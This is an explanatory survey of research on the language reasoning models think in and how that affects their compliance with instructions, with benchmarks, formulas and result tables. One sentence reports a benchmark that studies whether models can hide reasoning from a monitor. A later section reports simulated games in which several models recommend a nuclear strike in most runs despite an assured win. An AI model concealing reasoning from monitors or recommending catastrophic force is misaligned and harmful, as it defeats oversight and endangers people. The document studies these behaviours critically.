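# How the Language a Model Reasons In Affects Its Instruction Compliance

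## What does it mean for a model to reason in a language?

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In it, the model typically restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts over. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang et al., 2025) describes the process in two steps. The model first generates a trace r from the request x, then generates an answer y from both x and r. Because the trace is part of the input to the answer, changing its language could change how well the answer follows the user's instructions, even if the request stays the same.

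### Three languages in one exchange

The languages of the prompt x, the reasoning trace r and the answer y are called the prompt language, the reasoning language and the answer language respectively, and they can differ. Suppose a user gives the model a puzzle in German whose solution is a colour, and the reply must also be in German. A model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family will probably reason in English, reach "green", and then have to translate it as "grün". *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a collection of computer-generated puzzles in many languages, documents cases where the model finds the right colour but replies "green", so the checking program marks it wrong. Anyone counting only right and wrong answers would record this as a reasoning failure, although the reasoning was sound.

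A trace can also change language partway through, which linguists call code-switching. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model has to count how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model starts in English and works out that the least common multiple is 60. It then switches to Chinese to look for further multiples (the next one, 120, is too big) and returns to English to conclude that there is only one such number.

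Cases like this make the reasoning language a matter of degree, and researchers measure it in different ways. Wang and colleagues run a language detector on every line of the trace and report the mix of languages. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) label each trace with its main language, so a long English trace that contains a paragraph of Chinese counts as English.

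### What makes a language lower-resource

A lower-resource language is one with little text in a model's training data compared with English. Developers rarely publish that data in full, so researchers use proxies. Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere rank languages by their number of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their top tier has 20 million to 870 million pages per language and includes English, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese. Telugu is in the third of four tiers (400,000 to 5 million pages) and Swahili is in the bottom one (5,000 to 400,000). Groupings vary somewhat between papers. Kang and colleagues count Japanese as high-resource, while Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, count it as mid-resource. Both put Swahili and Telugu in the lowest group.

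Models learn to write long reasoning traces largely from examples, and these examples are skewed toward English much more than web text is. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that the most widely used open collections of reasoning traces are entirely in English. When NVIDIA extended one of its collections to five more languages, including German, it translated the prompts and responses but left the chain of thought in English. German is therefore rather poorly supplied with reasoning traces, even though it is high-resource by any count of web pages.

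### The default is English, and sometimes Chinese

By default, most reasoning models write their traces in English or Chinese, whatever language the user writes in. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) call these languages "reasoning hubs" in *Language Matters*. They gave questions in several languages to open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and ran a language detector on the trace and the answer separately. For two of Alibaba's models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the trace and the answer were in different languages over 90% of the time. The answers were in the user's language. Models generally reasoned about Japanese and Korean prompts in the prompt's language or a better-resourced one such as Chinese, but they consistently used English for Swahili and Telugu prompts.

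Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the split arises because developers generally reward the final answer, which pushes the answer towards the user's language but leaves the trace free to switch languages. Training data probably plays a part too. Models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs mixed languages more than the models it started from. For the largest, built on Llama 3.3 70B, the average entropy of the language mix (zero when all the text is in one language) rose from 0.07 to 0.23. DeepSeek has not published the language composition of that data, so attributing the increase to a large share of English and Chinese is still a guess.

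Newer models mostly show the same pattern. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned in English 93–100% of the time on translated competition mathematics. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did the same for most languages. MiMo-V2-Flash was the exception and reasoned in the language of the prompt 33% to 100% of the time, depending on the language. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking reasoned mostly in English on the competition problems, but entirely in the language of the question on INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge. Models also don't always answer in the user's language. Qwen3-32B answered Swahili prompts in Swahili only about half the time.

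Mofakhami and colleagues report similar figures for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from February 2026. With no instruction about language, it reasoned in the language of a non-English prompt 31% of the time on grade-school arithmetic and 0.2% of the time on harder mathematics. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, contains a possible exception, based on a very small sample. The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B wrote seven of nine traces mostly in Japanese when the prompt was Japanese, though its traces for Thai prompts often opened in English. None of these measurements covers the strongest closed models of late 2026.

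### Three ways to set the reasoning language

To isolate the effect of the reasoning language, an experimenter has to change r and keep x the same. Many comparisons don't do this. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that models do at least as well when they reason in English as when they reason in the local language. But its local-language condition also translates the entire prompt, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning language from that of the prompt language.

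The simplest method is to tell the model which language to reason in. Mofakhami and colleagues, for example, put "Think in the same language as the prompt." before the user's request. Anyone can do this with any model. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), and the model still generates every word of its trace. However, the added sentence can change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to language.

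*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a study of simulated launch decisions, helps separate the effect of the reasoning language from the effect of the instruction that sets it. It combines English and Japanese prompts with a forceful instruction to do all internal analysis in English or Japanese, and runs Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 30 times in each of the four combinations. Every combination includes the instruction, so comparisons between them are fair. An English prompt with an instruction to reason in English asks for what the model would most likely have done anyway, so any difference from a plain English prompt probably comes from the added instruction rather than a change of language. Models also often ignore instructions about which language to reason in, above all for lower-resource languages.

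A prefill supplies the first words of the trace in a chosen language, and the model continues in that language. To choose the words, Tam and colleagues collected traces that each model had written in each language and took the most common opening from the first five to ten tokens: "Okay" for English, "Primero" for Spanish, "Kwa" for Swahili. The user's request and the model's weights stay identical, which makes this the cleanest way to isolate the reasoning language. In their safety test, QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 model kept to the user's language in more than 97% of cases after a prefill in that language.

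A prefill disturbs the opening of the trace. Mofakhami and colleagues warn that a forced phrase can steer the model away from the path it would otherwise have taken and reduce its accuracy. The openings also differ in meaning across languages, so "Okay" and "Primero" (first) make different continuations likely. Tam and colleagues found that Chinese prefills correlated with more subgoal setting (0.51) and English ones with more working backwards from the goal (0.30). Both arms of their comparison had a prefill, "Okay" in one and the local opening in the other, so neither had an undisturbed trace. People who use a model through a hosted platform usually cannot prefill the trace themselves, and the provider would have to do it for them.

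Wang and colleagues use a similar but more forceful method, blocking every token in an unwanted script while the model writes its trace. This leaves the prompt unchanged, but the interference lasts for the whole trace, and the method cannot separate languages that share an alphabet, such as Swahili and English.

Fine-tuning, which is further training with chosen examples or a chosen reward, changes the model's weights so that it reasons in the desired language without edits to the prompt or trace at test time. Mofakhami and colleagues machine-translated English traces into 44 languages and trained a small model, Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, on them. It reasons in the language of the prompt more than 93% of the time on each of six benchmarks.

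Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, used reinforcement learning instead. They rewarded models for correct answers. If an answer was correct, they added up to 50% of that reward for the right format and up to another 50% for the right reasoning language. When they rewarded reasoning in the training language, the models used it in 94.9% of outputs on prompts in that language. But a reward can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows occasionally, so they left out every model-language pair in which fewer than 2.5% of the initial traces used the target language. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason, Chinese was the only non-English language left.

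Fine-tuning leaves the experimenter comparing two models that may differ in more than the language of their traces. Dobler and colleagues found that training in a particular language sometimes severely reduced performance on other tasks in other languages. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a Japanese version of Qwen3 to reason in Japanese and compared it with strong English-reasoning models, a fairly loose match. Mofakhami and colleagues made a closer comparison by training a second model from the same base on the same data, but with every trace in English.

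Before translating their data, they removed prompts with exact word counts, length limits or formatting requirements, because such constraints are hard to preserve in translation. The translated traces therefore give the model little practice in following rules that a program can check.

### Three things called compliance

Instruction compliance is how often a model does what its instructions require. Once there is a trace, that can mean obeying an instruction about the trace itself, such as "think in Swahili". The measure for this is language compliance, the share of traces in the requested language. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, write it as

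$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat{\ell}_i^{\,r}=\ell_i]$$

where N is the number of problems, ℓ with index i is the language requested for problem i, and the symbol with the hat is the language that a detector finds in the trace. The bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. They compute the same share for answers, and the two can come far apart. On the hardest mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fell below 90% for its traces in five of eight languages, and for its answers in none. Told to reason in Arabic, it never did.

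Constraints on the answer are closer to what most people mean by following instructions. Examples include using exactly three paragraphs, leaving out a certain word, and replying in German. Such a constraint is verifiable if a program can check it. The model that replied "green" solved the puzzle correctly but broke a constraint, which is why a drop in either accuracy or compliance is poor evidence about the other.

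Refusal is a separate kind of compliance, in which a model follows its developer's safety rules instead of the user's request. Those rules come mostly from training rather than from the prompt. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, so lower is better. Tam and colleagues measured it separately from accuracy, using 2,000 prompts that had set off OpenAI's moderation filter. A model's result on one of these measures is weak evidence of how it will do on the others. It could ignore a request to think in Telugu and still write three paragraphs as asked, or follow the format perfectly in an answer it should have refused to give.

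### The trace is not the computation

All of these methods act on text that people can read. They do not determine which language, if any, the network uses for its internal computation. Liu and colleagues used prefills to make three smaller models derived from R1 write traces in 11 languages. They then applied the logit lens, a technique that shows which word a model would produce if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The correct answer emerged across the layers in much the same way in every language, broadly following the pattern seen in English. Wang and colleagues used the same technique and found a consistent bias towards Latin script in the internal representations of the models they studied. The logit lens is an imperfect probe, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, but both results suggest that making a model write in a particular language does not make it compute in that language.

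Liu and colleagues also cut reasoning traces short and asked the model to answer immediately. Before writing any trace, the model answered about a fifth of grade-school problems correctly in English, French and Chinese, but far fewer in Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, early correct answers were rare in every language. The model therefore seems to need the text it writes on hard tasks, which gives the language of that text more chance to matter.

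## Do models obey an instruction to think in a given language?

An instruction such as "think in Swahili" sets the reasoning language only if the model obeys it. If the model keeps reasoning in English, the experiment provides no evidence about reasoning in Swahili.

### Models follow rules less well in the trace than in the answer

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 300 questions, each paired with one rule for the reasoning trace. The questions range from grade-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and graduate-level science. There are six kinds of rule, all of which software can check: reason in a named language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, or use no commas.

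Six open-weight models were each tested twice on every item. In one run, the rule applied to the reasoning trace. In the other, the model had to set out its reasoning in the visible answer, and the rule applied there. Compliance averaged 15.6% in the trace and 57.3% in the answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking had the highest compliance in the answer, at 78.7%, but its compliance in the trace was 25.0%.

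Models followed the language rule more often than any of the other five rules. Every model scored over 27% on it and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%, while no model ever produced a trace in JSON or in capitals. However, of the 300 items, 52 test language, and 14 of those ask for English. A model that ignored the rule and always reasoned in English would pass those 14 and score 27%, so the weakest models may have been doing little more than that.

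The other 38 items ask for French (11), Arabic (7), Russian (6), Chinese (6), Spanish (5) and Hindi (3). None of these is clearly a lower-resource language, so although *ReasonIF* is good evidence that models control their traces poorly, it provides almost no evidence about whether they would think in Swahili or Telugu when asked.

### Some well-resourced languages fail too

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolyMath*, tested several of the missing languages. Their benchmark has 500 mathematics problems in 18 languages, with translations corrected by language experts. They tested three reasoning models, first with no instruction about language and then with an instruction to respond in the language of the question. The table gives the percentage of traces in that language without and with the instruction.

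| Question language | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.8 → 97.6 | 0.0 → 12.6 | 48.4 → 98.2 |
| German | 0.6 → 80.2 | 9.4 → 39.2 | 49.8 → 98.1 |
| French | 0.0 → 8.4 | 0.0 → 0.4 | 73.2 → 98.4 |
| Spanish | 0.0 → 3.2 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 66.2 → 98.4 |
| Thai | 51.4 → 62.0 | 4.2 → 48.1 | 16.8 → 97.3 |
| Bengali | 8.2 → 56.2 | 36.0 → 59.8 | 2.4 → 50.4 |
| Swahili | 1.8 → 55.2 | 0.2 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 35.9 |
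| Telugu | 8.8 → 27.6 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 1.6 → 23.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the expected pattern. It nearly always obeyed in the European languages and Thai, about half the time in Bengali, and much less in Swahili and Telugu. The other two models don't. QwQ-32B switched to Swahili in more than half of its traces but to Spanish in only 3%, although the web has far more text in Spanish. The amount of training text probably can't explain that difference, or why the instruction worked for Italian but not for Spanish.

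An instruction to respond in English worked much better, with 91% to nearly 100% of traces in English on average. The exceptions were questions in languages that a model already reasoned in by default. QwQ-32B reasoned in English for only 33% of Chinese questions and 36% of Russian ones, and DeepSeek-R1 for 20% of Chinese ones. Models tested in Greek also often don't follow an instruction to "think in English" (see a later section).

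Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found similar gaps in a different family of models. They translated hard mathematics and science questions into ten languages and asked for reasoning in each of the resulting 11 languages, sometimes different from the language of the question. Their main example is a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. When told to think in Russian, it did so in at least 80% of cases, whatever the language of the question. When told to think in French, it nearly always used English, even for French questions, and when told to think in Japanese, it mostly used Chinese.

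How often a model obeys an instruction to think in a given language depends partly on the language of the question. The same model, told to think in German, did so about 96% of the time for German questions, 30% for English questions and 7% for Bengali ones.

### A prefill raises compliance and lowers accuracy

Qi and colleagues then added the prefill "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into the user's language. This is more explicit than the single opening word Tam and colleagues used. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the prefill raised the 32B model's language compliance from 46% to 98%, while its accuracy fell from 26% to 17%.

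The other five models behaved similarly. Across all six, compliance on AIME ranged from 28% to 49% with the instruction alone and from 84% to 98% with the prefill. The smaller models were at the lower end of the prefill range. Accuracy fell for every model on both AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

On grade-school arithmetic, by contrast, the 32B model already obeyed the plain instruction 94% of the time, and the prefill raised this to 99% without reducing accuracy (70.2% before, 71.7% after). The smaller models lost some accuracy, but usually less than on the hard problems. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models depend on their written reasoning mainly for hard problems.

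Some of the loss could come from the forced opening rather than from the language. Qi and colleagues found some evidence against this. Their 32B model was more accurate when it reasoned in English, even on non-English questions, and the difference was especially clear when every language had a forced opening. If forced openings caused the whole loss, the English one should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The comparison isn't perfect, because the openings differ in wording.

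*PolyMath* found a similar drop in scores with an instruction and no prefill. Wang, Zhang and colleagues score models from 0 to 100 and give harder problems more weight. After the instruction, QwQ-32B's score fell from 40.0 to 28.0 in Swahili, from 50.7 to 43.5 in German and from 49.6 to 46.5 in Italian, three languages in which it largely or partly obeyed. DeepSeek-R1 was given the same instruction in Swahili, ignored it about 90% of the time, and lost only 1.3 points. That small loss doesn't show that reasoning in Swahili has little effect on R1's score, because its traces were rarely in Swahili.

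### How to score the language of a trace

All these percentages depend on what counts as a trace "in" a language. Mofakhami and colleagues use the most lenient rule, under which a trace passes if its main language is the requested one, even if whole paragraphs are in another.

The rule in *PolyMath* is stricter. The detector can report several languages for one text, and a trace passes only if the detector reports the correct language and no other. A trace with a clearly visible second language fails, but a few stray words may still get through because the detector analyzes the text as a whole.

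To catch those, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *AdaMame*, use a measure called the language confusion pass rate. It combines a line-level rate L, which checks the language one line at a time, with a word-level rate W, which looks for individual words in the wrong language. The combination is their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{LCPR}=\frac{2LW}{L+W}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If 90% of traces pass the line check and only 10% pass the word check, the ordinary average is 50% but the LCPR is 18%. A model therefore can't make up for frequent stray words by getting most of its lines right.

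By this measure, the instruction had very little effect on one small model. Ki and colleagues gave grade-school problems in several languages to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Telling it to reason in the language of the question raised its LCPR from 57.5 to 58.3. The score rose by about six points in the five languages they later used for training (French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai) and fell slightly across the rest, which include Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

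A fourth method gives partial credit. In *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026), a study of how models start their traces, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis had a second language model estimate what fraction of each trace was in Spanish. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the traces were in Spanish, or that every trace was half in Spanish. The four methods measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

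### Traces that change language partway

The choice of rule matters most for traces that start in one language and switch to another. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted each point where the text switched between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas, which look the same in both languages. They didn't tell the models which language to use, so the counts show how often models switch without such an instruction and don't measure compliance.

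QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese problems from MATH500, a standard mathematics test. It switched about seven times per problem on average. With English versions of the same problems, it mixed languages in only 0.6% of responses.

Yet only 4.28% of the words and word fragments in its responses to Chinese problems were in English. Most of the mixed responses would therefore pass a test that checks only the main language, and the model could score above 90%. It would score below 25% on a test that allows no mixing.

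Li and colleagues describe four kinds of language switch. The most common is a short phrase, such as "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The others are English technical terms like "polynomial long division", stock phrases like "wait a minute" or "Final Answer", and a complete change of language when the model gets stuck. In one example of a complete change, a Chinese trace reaches "maybe I made a mistake in calculating the cross product" and continues in English. The model often fails to solve the problem even after switching.

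Longer traces also switched languages slightly more often relative to their length, and harder problems produced longer traces. This may partly explain why language compliance is so much worse on competition problems than on arithmetic, because the model has more text in which to drift and more chances to get stuck.

Language mixing seems to come from reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. The ordinary chat version of the model behind QwQ mixed languages in 8.8% of its responses to Chinese problems, compared with 77.4% for QwQ-32B-Preview. The rate fell to 29.2% in the later QwQ-32B, which Li and colleagues think could reflect an added constraint on language consistency. DeepSeek-R1 had a similar rate of 27.1%.

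Forcing a model to reason strictly in one language may help or hurt its accuracy, depending on the material. When Li and colleagues blocked every English word in QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to Chinese problems, its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. The same block improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, probably because the model was better at that kind of problem in Chinese. All of this evidence comes from Chinese and English, these models' two strongest languages, and a model reasoning in Telugu might switch languages for different reasons.

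### Much of the failure happens at the first word

Language is one of many features of a trace that a user might want to control. CoT-Control, a 2026 benchmark by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, tests three kinds of control: adding something to the trace (such as a marker before each sentence), changing its style, and leaving something out (such as a particular word). According to a summary by Van Deventer and colleagues, models mostly failed to follow these instructions in their traces but readily followed them in their answers. Larger models did better. Chen and colleagues were interested in whether a model could hide its reasoning from a monitor, which a later section discusses.

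Van Deventer and colleagues looked for the cause by examining how models begin their traces, using eight control tasks, one of which is to reason in Spanish. Without any instruction, Qwen3-32B began with "Okay" with 99.89% probability. With instructions such as "reason in Spanish" or "use capital letters", the probability was still 99.40%. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was almost as fixed in how it began. For four tasks where the researchers could check each word against the rule (capitals, replacing letters with digits, sentence markers and numbered sentences), the instruction made openings that followed the rule more likely, but their total probability stayed below 0.25%.

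They then tried two ways around this. The first was to prefill a single token from a Spanish trace. With the instruction alone, the average Spanish score was 0.04 for Qwen3-32B and 0.07 for OLMo. Adding the token raised the scores to 0.88 and 0.91, and extending the prefill to 64 tokens made little further difference. The scores exclude the prefilled text.

In the second test, they gave the models no Spanish and only banned "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word, leaving the model to choose another. This raised the Spanish score from 0.03 to 0.51 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.06 to 0.78 for OLMo. This result is more telling than the first because it shows that the models could both understand the instruction and write a Spanish trace. The main obstacle was an ingrained habit of opening in English.

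This explanation doesn't cover everything. GLM-5.2, a newer model from Z.ai with more varied openings, scored 0.64 in Spanish with the instruction alone and only 0.42 with a one-token prefill. A better opening also did little to improve compliance with instructions to leave out a given word. In a language such as Telugu, a model might begin correctly but lack the vocabulary or practice to continue. The Spanish results therefore don't show how much of the failure in lower-resource languages a different first word would fix.

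### Newer models range from almost never to almost always

Van Deventer and colleagues also gave the plain Spanish instruction to 12 open-weight models, including several from 2026. The scores below are the average fraction of each model's trace that was in Spanish, as judged by the second model.

| Model | Spanish score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.88 |
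| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.18 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 |

Compliance rose from 0.02 to 0.96 between Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B, but fell from 0.88 to 0.18 between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and V4-Pro. Newer models are not generally more compliant, and one model's score is a poor guide to its successor's.

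*ReasonIF* reported perfect language compliance for DeepSeek-R1 on a set that included 16 requests for French or Spanish, while *PolyMath* found 1% or less compliance in both languages. DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, in May 2025, and the results may conflict because the two teams tested different versions. The teams also used different prompts, and *ReasonIF*'s forbids any other language outright.

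A model can score high in Spanish and still control its reasoning poorly in other ways. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.00 when told to leave out a particular word and 0.03 when told to avoid the first person. Among the 12 models, those better at changing style or adding material tended to be somewhat worse at leaving things out, but 12 models are too few to establish much.

Most of these questions were fairly easy multiple-choice items about common sense and school science. Scores on competition mathematics would probably be lower, given what Qi and colleagues found. The study tested only Spanish, so it doesn't show whether a model like Qwen3.6-27B would do as well in Swahili.

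### Feedback, examples and fine-tuning

One simple remedy is to tell the model that it broke the rule and let it try again. When Kwon and colleagues did this, compliance in the trace rose by 16.6 points on average across their six kinds of rule, but it stayed below 45% for every model. Part of the gain was an artefact, because models often wrote less on the second attempt, which brought them under the word limit.

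Showing GLM-5.2 an example of a reasoning trace in the requested language raised its Spanish score from 0.45 to 0.75 in the experiments by Van Deventer and colleagues. The same kind of example made no difference to Qwen3-32B, which still began its reasoning in English.

Fine-tuning raised compliance more. Kwon and colleagues rewrote traces from GPT-OSS-20B to follow the rules, then trained the model on 238 of the rewritten traces. They used simple programs for most of the rewriting and GPT-4o for the language and word-limit rules. Compliance in the trace rose from 0.11 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.73. Adding another 715 examples raised compliance to 0.44 and lowered accuracy to 0.68. These figures are averages over all six rules, so they don't show how much compliance with the language rule improved, and the test still included no clearly lower-resource language.

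Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on as few as 100 worked solutions in each of three lower-resource languages, Japanese, Thai and Telugu. The model then reasoned in the requested language more often, but its accuracy still suffered. Other teams reward a model during reinforcement learning for using the requested language, and a later section covers whether that avoids the trade-off.

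## Does the reasoning language change decisions when the prompt stays the same?

Models sometimes judge the same case differently in different languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read the story and reasoned in English, but sided with them when it read a Chinese translation and reasoned in Chinese.

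Both the prompt language and the reasoning language changed between those runs. Comparing an all-English run with an all-Chinese run therefore can't show whether the model understood the Chinese story differently or reasoned about it differently in Chinese. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) has the same problem. It found that models' moral judgements differ across six languages, but each prompt also made the model reason in the prompt's language.

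### Testing all four combinations

A two-by-two design adds the two mixed combinations, the English story with Chinese reasoning and the Chinese story with English reasoning. Each mixed run differs from a matched run in only one language. In the paternity case, the verdict followed the reasoning language regardless of the story's language.

To measure the two effects, let Y(s, t) be the outcome when the prompt is in language s and the reasoning in language t. The outcome could be, for example, the percentage of cases in which a model condemns someone. For two languages A and B, the formulas of Li, Kang and De Bie come to

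$$\Delta_{\text{prompt}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(B,A)-Y(A,A)|+|Y(B,B)-Y(A,B)|\Big)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(A,B)-Y(A,A)|+|Y(B,B)-Y(B,A)|\Big)$$

The first formula measures how much the outcome changes when only the prompt language changes, averaged over the two reasoning languages. The second does the same for the reasoning language, averaged over the two prompt languages. Both use absolute values, so they measure the size of the change but not its direction, and a rise in one comparison can't cancel a fall in the other.

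The design assumes that the model reasons in the language it was told to use, which models often don't do. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, therefore plan to count every run under its assigned language, even if the model used another. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. If they kept only the runs where the model used the assigned language, one condition might end up with easier problems than another, because models tend to drift out of the assigned language on harder problems. Counting every run, however, measures the effect of asking for a language, which can differ from the effect of using it.

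Zhu and Wang also keep the answer in a language-neutral form, so the answer language doesn't change with the reasoning language. They plan 47,520 runs on 240 problems in eight languages, but have published only the protocol so far.

### A nuclear launch game

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, by Rian Touchent, has results for all four combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advises Alpha, a fictional country competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource. After nine rounds of escalation, the model chooses one action for the last round, from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and Beta can't retaliate. In the version used for the two-by-two test, Alpha holds 55% of the resource and Beta 10%, so Alpha will win without launching. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because some models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to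 answer direct questions about nuclear strikes (a later section covers refusals).

The table gives the percentage of runs in which Sonnet launched.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

Switching the reasoning from English to Japanese reduced launches by 56 points with the English prompt and by 73 points with the Japanese one. Switching the prompt reduced them by 13 points with English reasoning and by 30 with Japanese reasoning. The formulas then give

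$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}=\frac{56+73}{2}=64.5\qquad\Delta_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{13+30}{2}=21.5$$

On average, changing the reasoning language had three times the effect of changing the prompt language. Because all four differences go in the same direction, the two average effects add up to 86 points, the whole gap between the all-English and all-Japanese runs. Comparing only those runs would have shown the same gap, but not how much of it came from the reasoning language and how much from the prompt language.

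The prompt language made a statistically significant difference when the model reasoned in Japanese, but not when it reasoned in English. With Japanese reasoning, launches fell from 11 in 30 runs to 2 in 30 when the prompt was also in Japanese, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Touchent therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the reasoning language drives the effect and the prompt language does not.

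### How far the launch result reaches

The percentages are rough because each combination was run only thirty times. The 37% figure, for instance, is compatible with a true launch rate of about 20% to 56%. The effect of the reasoning language is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation, but its exact size is uncertain.

The instruction that set the reasoning language is a bigger problem. Without it, Sonnet launched in 40% of the all-English runs and none of the all-Japanese ones. Forcefully telling it to do all its analysis in English raised the all-English launch rate to 93%, while the all-Japanese rate was 7% with the equivalent instruction. The added English sentence alone moved the launch rate by 53 points, almost as much as the 56 points from switching the reasoning language under an English prompt. It also helped widen the gap between the all-English and all-Japanese runs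 from 40 points to 86. The reasoning language might matter much less without the instruction.

It is also unclear whether the Japanese text itself changed the decision. The prompt asked Sonnet to give its chosen action before its reasoning. Models write from beginning to end, so if Sonnet kept to that order, it chose the action before writing its visible reasoning. Any earlier deliberation was hidden, and Touchent acknowledges that it may have been in another language. The experiment is good evidence that asking for Japanese reasoning changes the decision, but weaker evidence that reasoning in Japanese does.

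The same caution applies to the moral language in Sonnet's replies. In the 30 English runs without the added instruction, Sonnet used words such as "civilians" or "ethical" in 13 replies and launched in only one of those runs. It launched in 11 of the 17 runs without such words. Touchent suggests that the moral words reflect a different way of reasoning, but words written after a choice could equally be a justification for it.

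Touchent suggests the effect arises because Japanese text associates nuclear weapons with their victims. For example, Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and objects exposed to the atomic bombs. This may be part of the reason, but French has no such prefix, and French prompts also reduced Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was winning. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 reasoning texts.

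The two-by-two test covered only Sonnet. Touchent also ran the game on nine models in four languages without the added instruction, so the language of the whole prompt changed. In the two scenarios where Alpha wasn't losing, the three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 English runs and 5 of 180 Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate when winning was 53% in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese.

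The other five models launched in nearly every condition. Four of them (GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) launched in at least 83% of runs in every language. Touchent argues that language can change a decision only when the model's choice is already uncertain. That would fit most of the results, but the Japanese effect did not appear in every model whose choice was uncertain. When winning, Gemini 3 Flash launched in 79% of English runs and slightly more often in Japanese, at 85%.

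Launch rates this high also seem specific to this game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its responses. In Touchent's game, unlike in most real or imagined crises, the model is told that its leaders expect to win, and launching guarantees a win without risk.

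Jensen and colleagues didn't vary the language, but they asked every question five times with the answer options shuffled, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. If reordering the options alone often changes a model's answer, a result from a single scenario could look quite different in the next one.

### Moral dilemmas in English and Chinese

Li, Kang and De Bie used far more cases. They collected 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese collection of moral questions. Language models translated each set into the other language. The models under test then had to give a one-letter verdict on whether the narrator had acted wrongly, with a short explanation.

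Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations. Kimi-K2 and Llama 4 Maverick don't write reasoning traces, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to. The results may therefore not apply to models that don't switch reasoning language when instructed.

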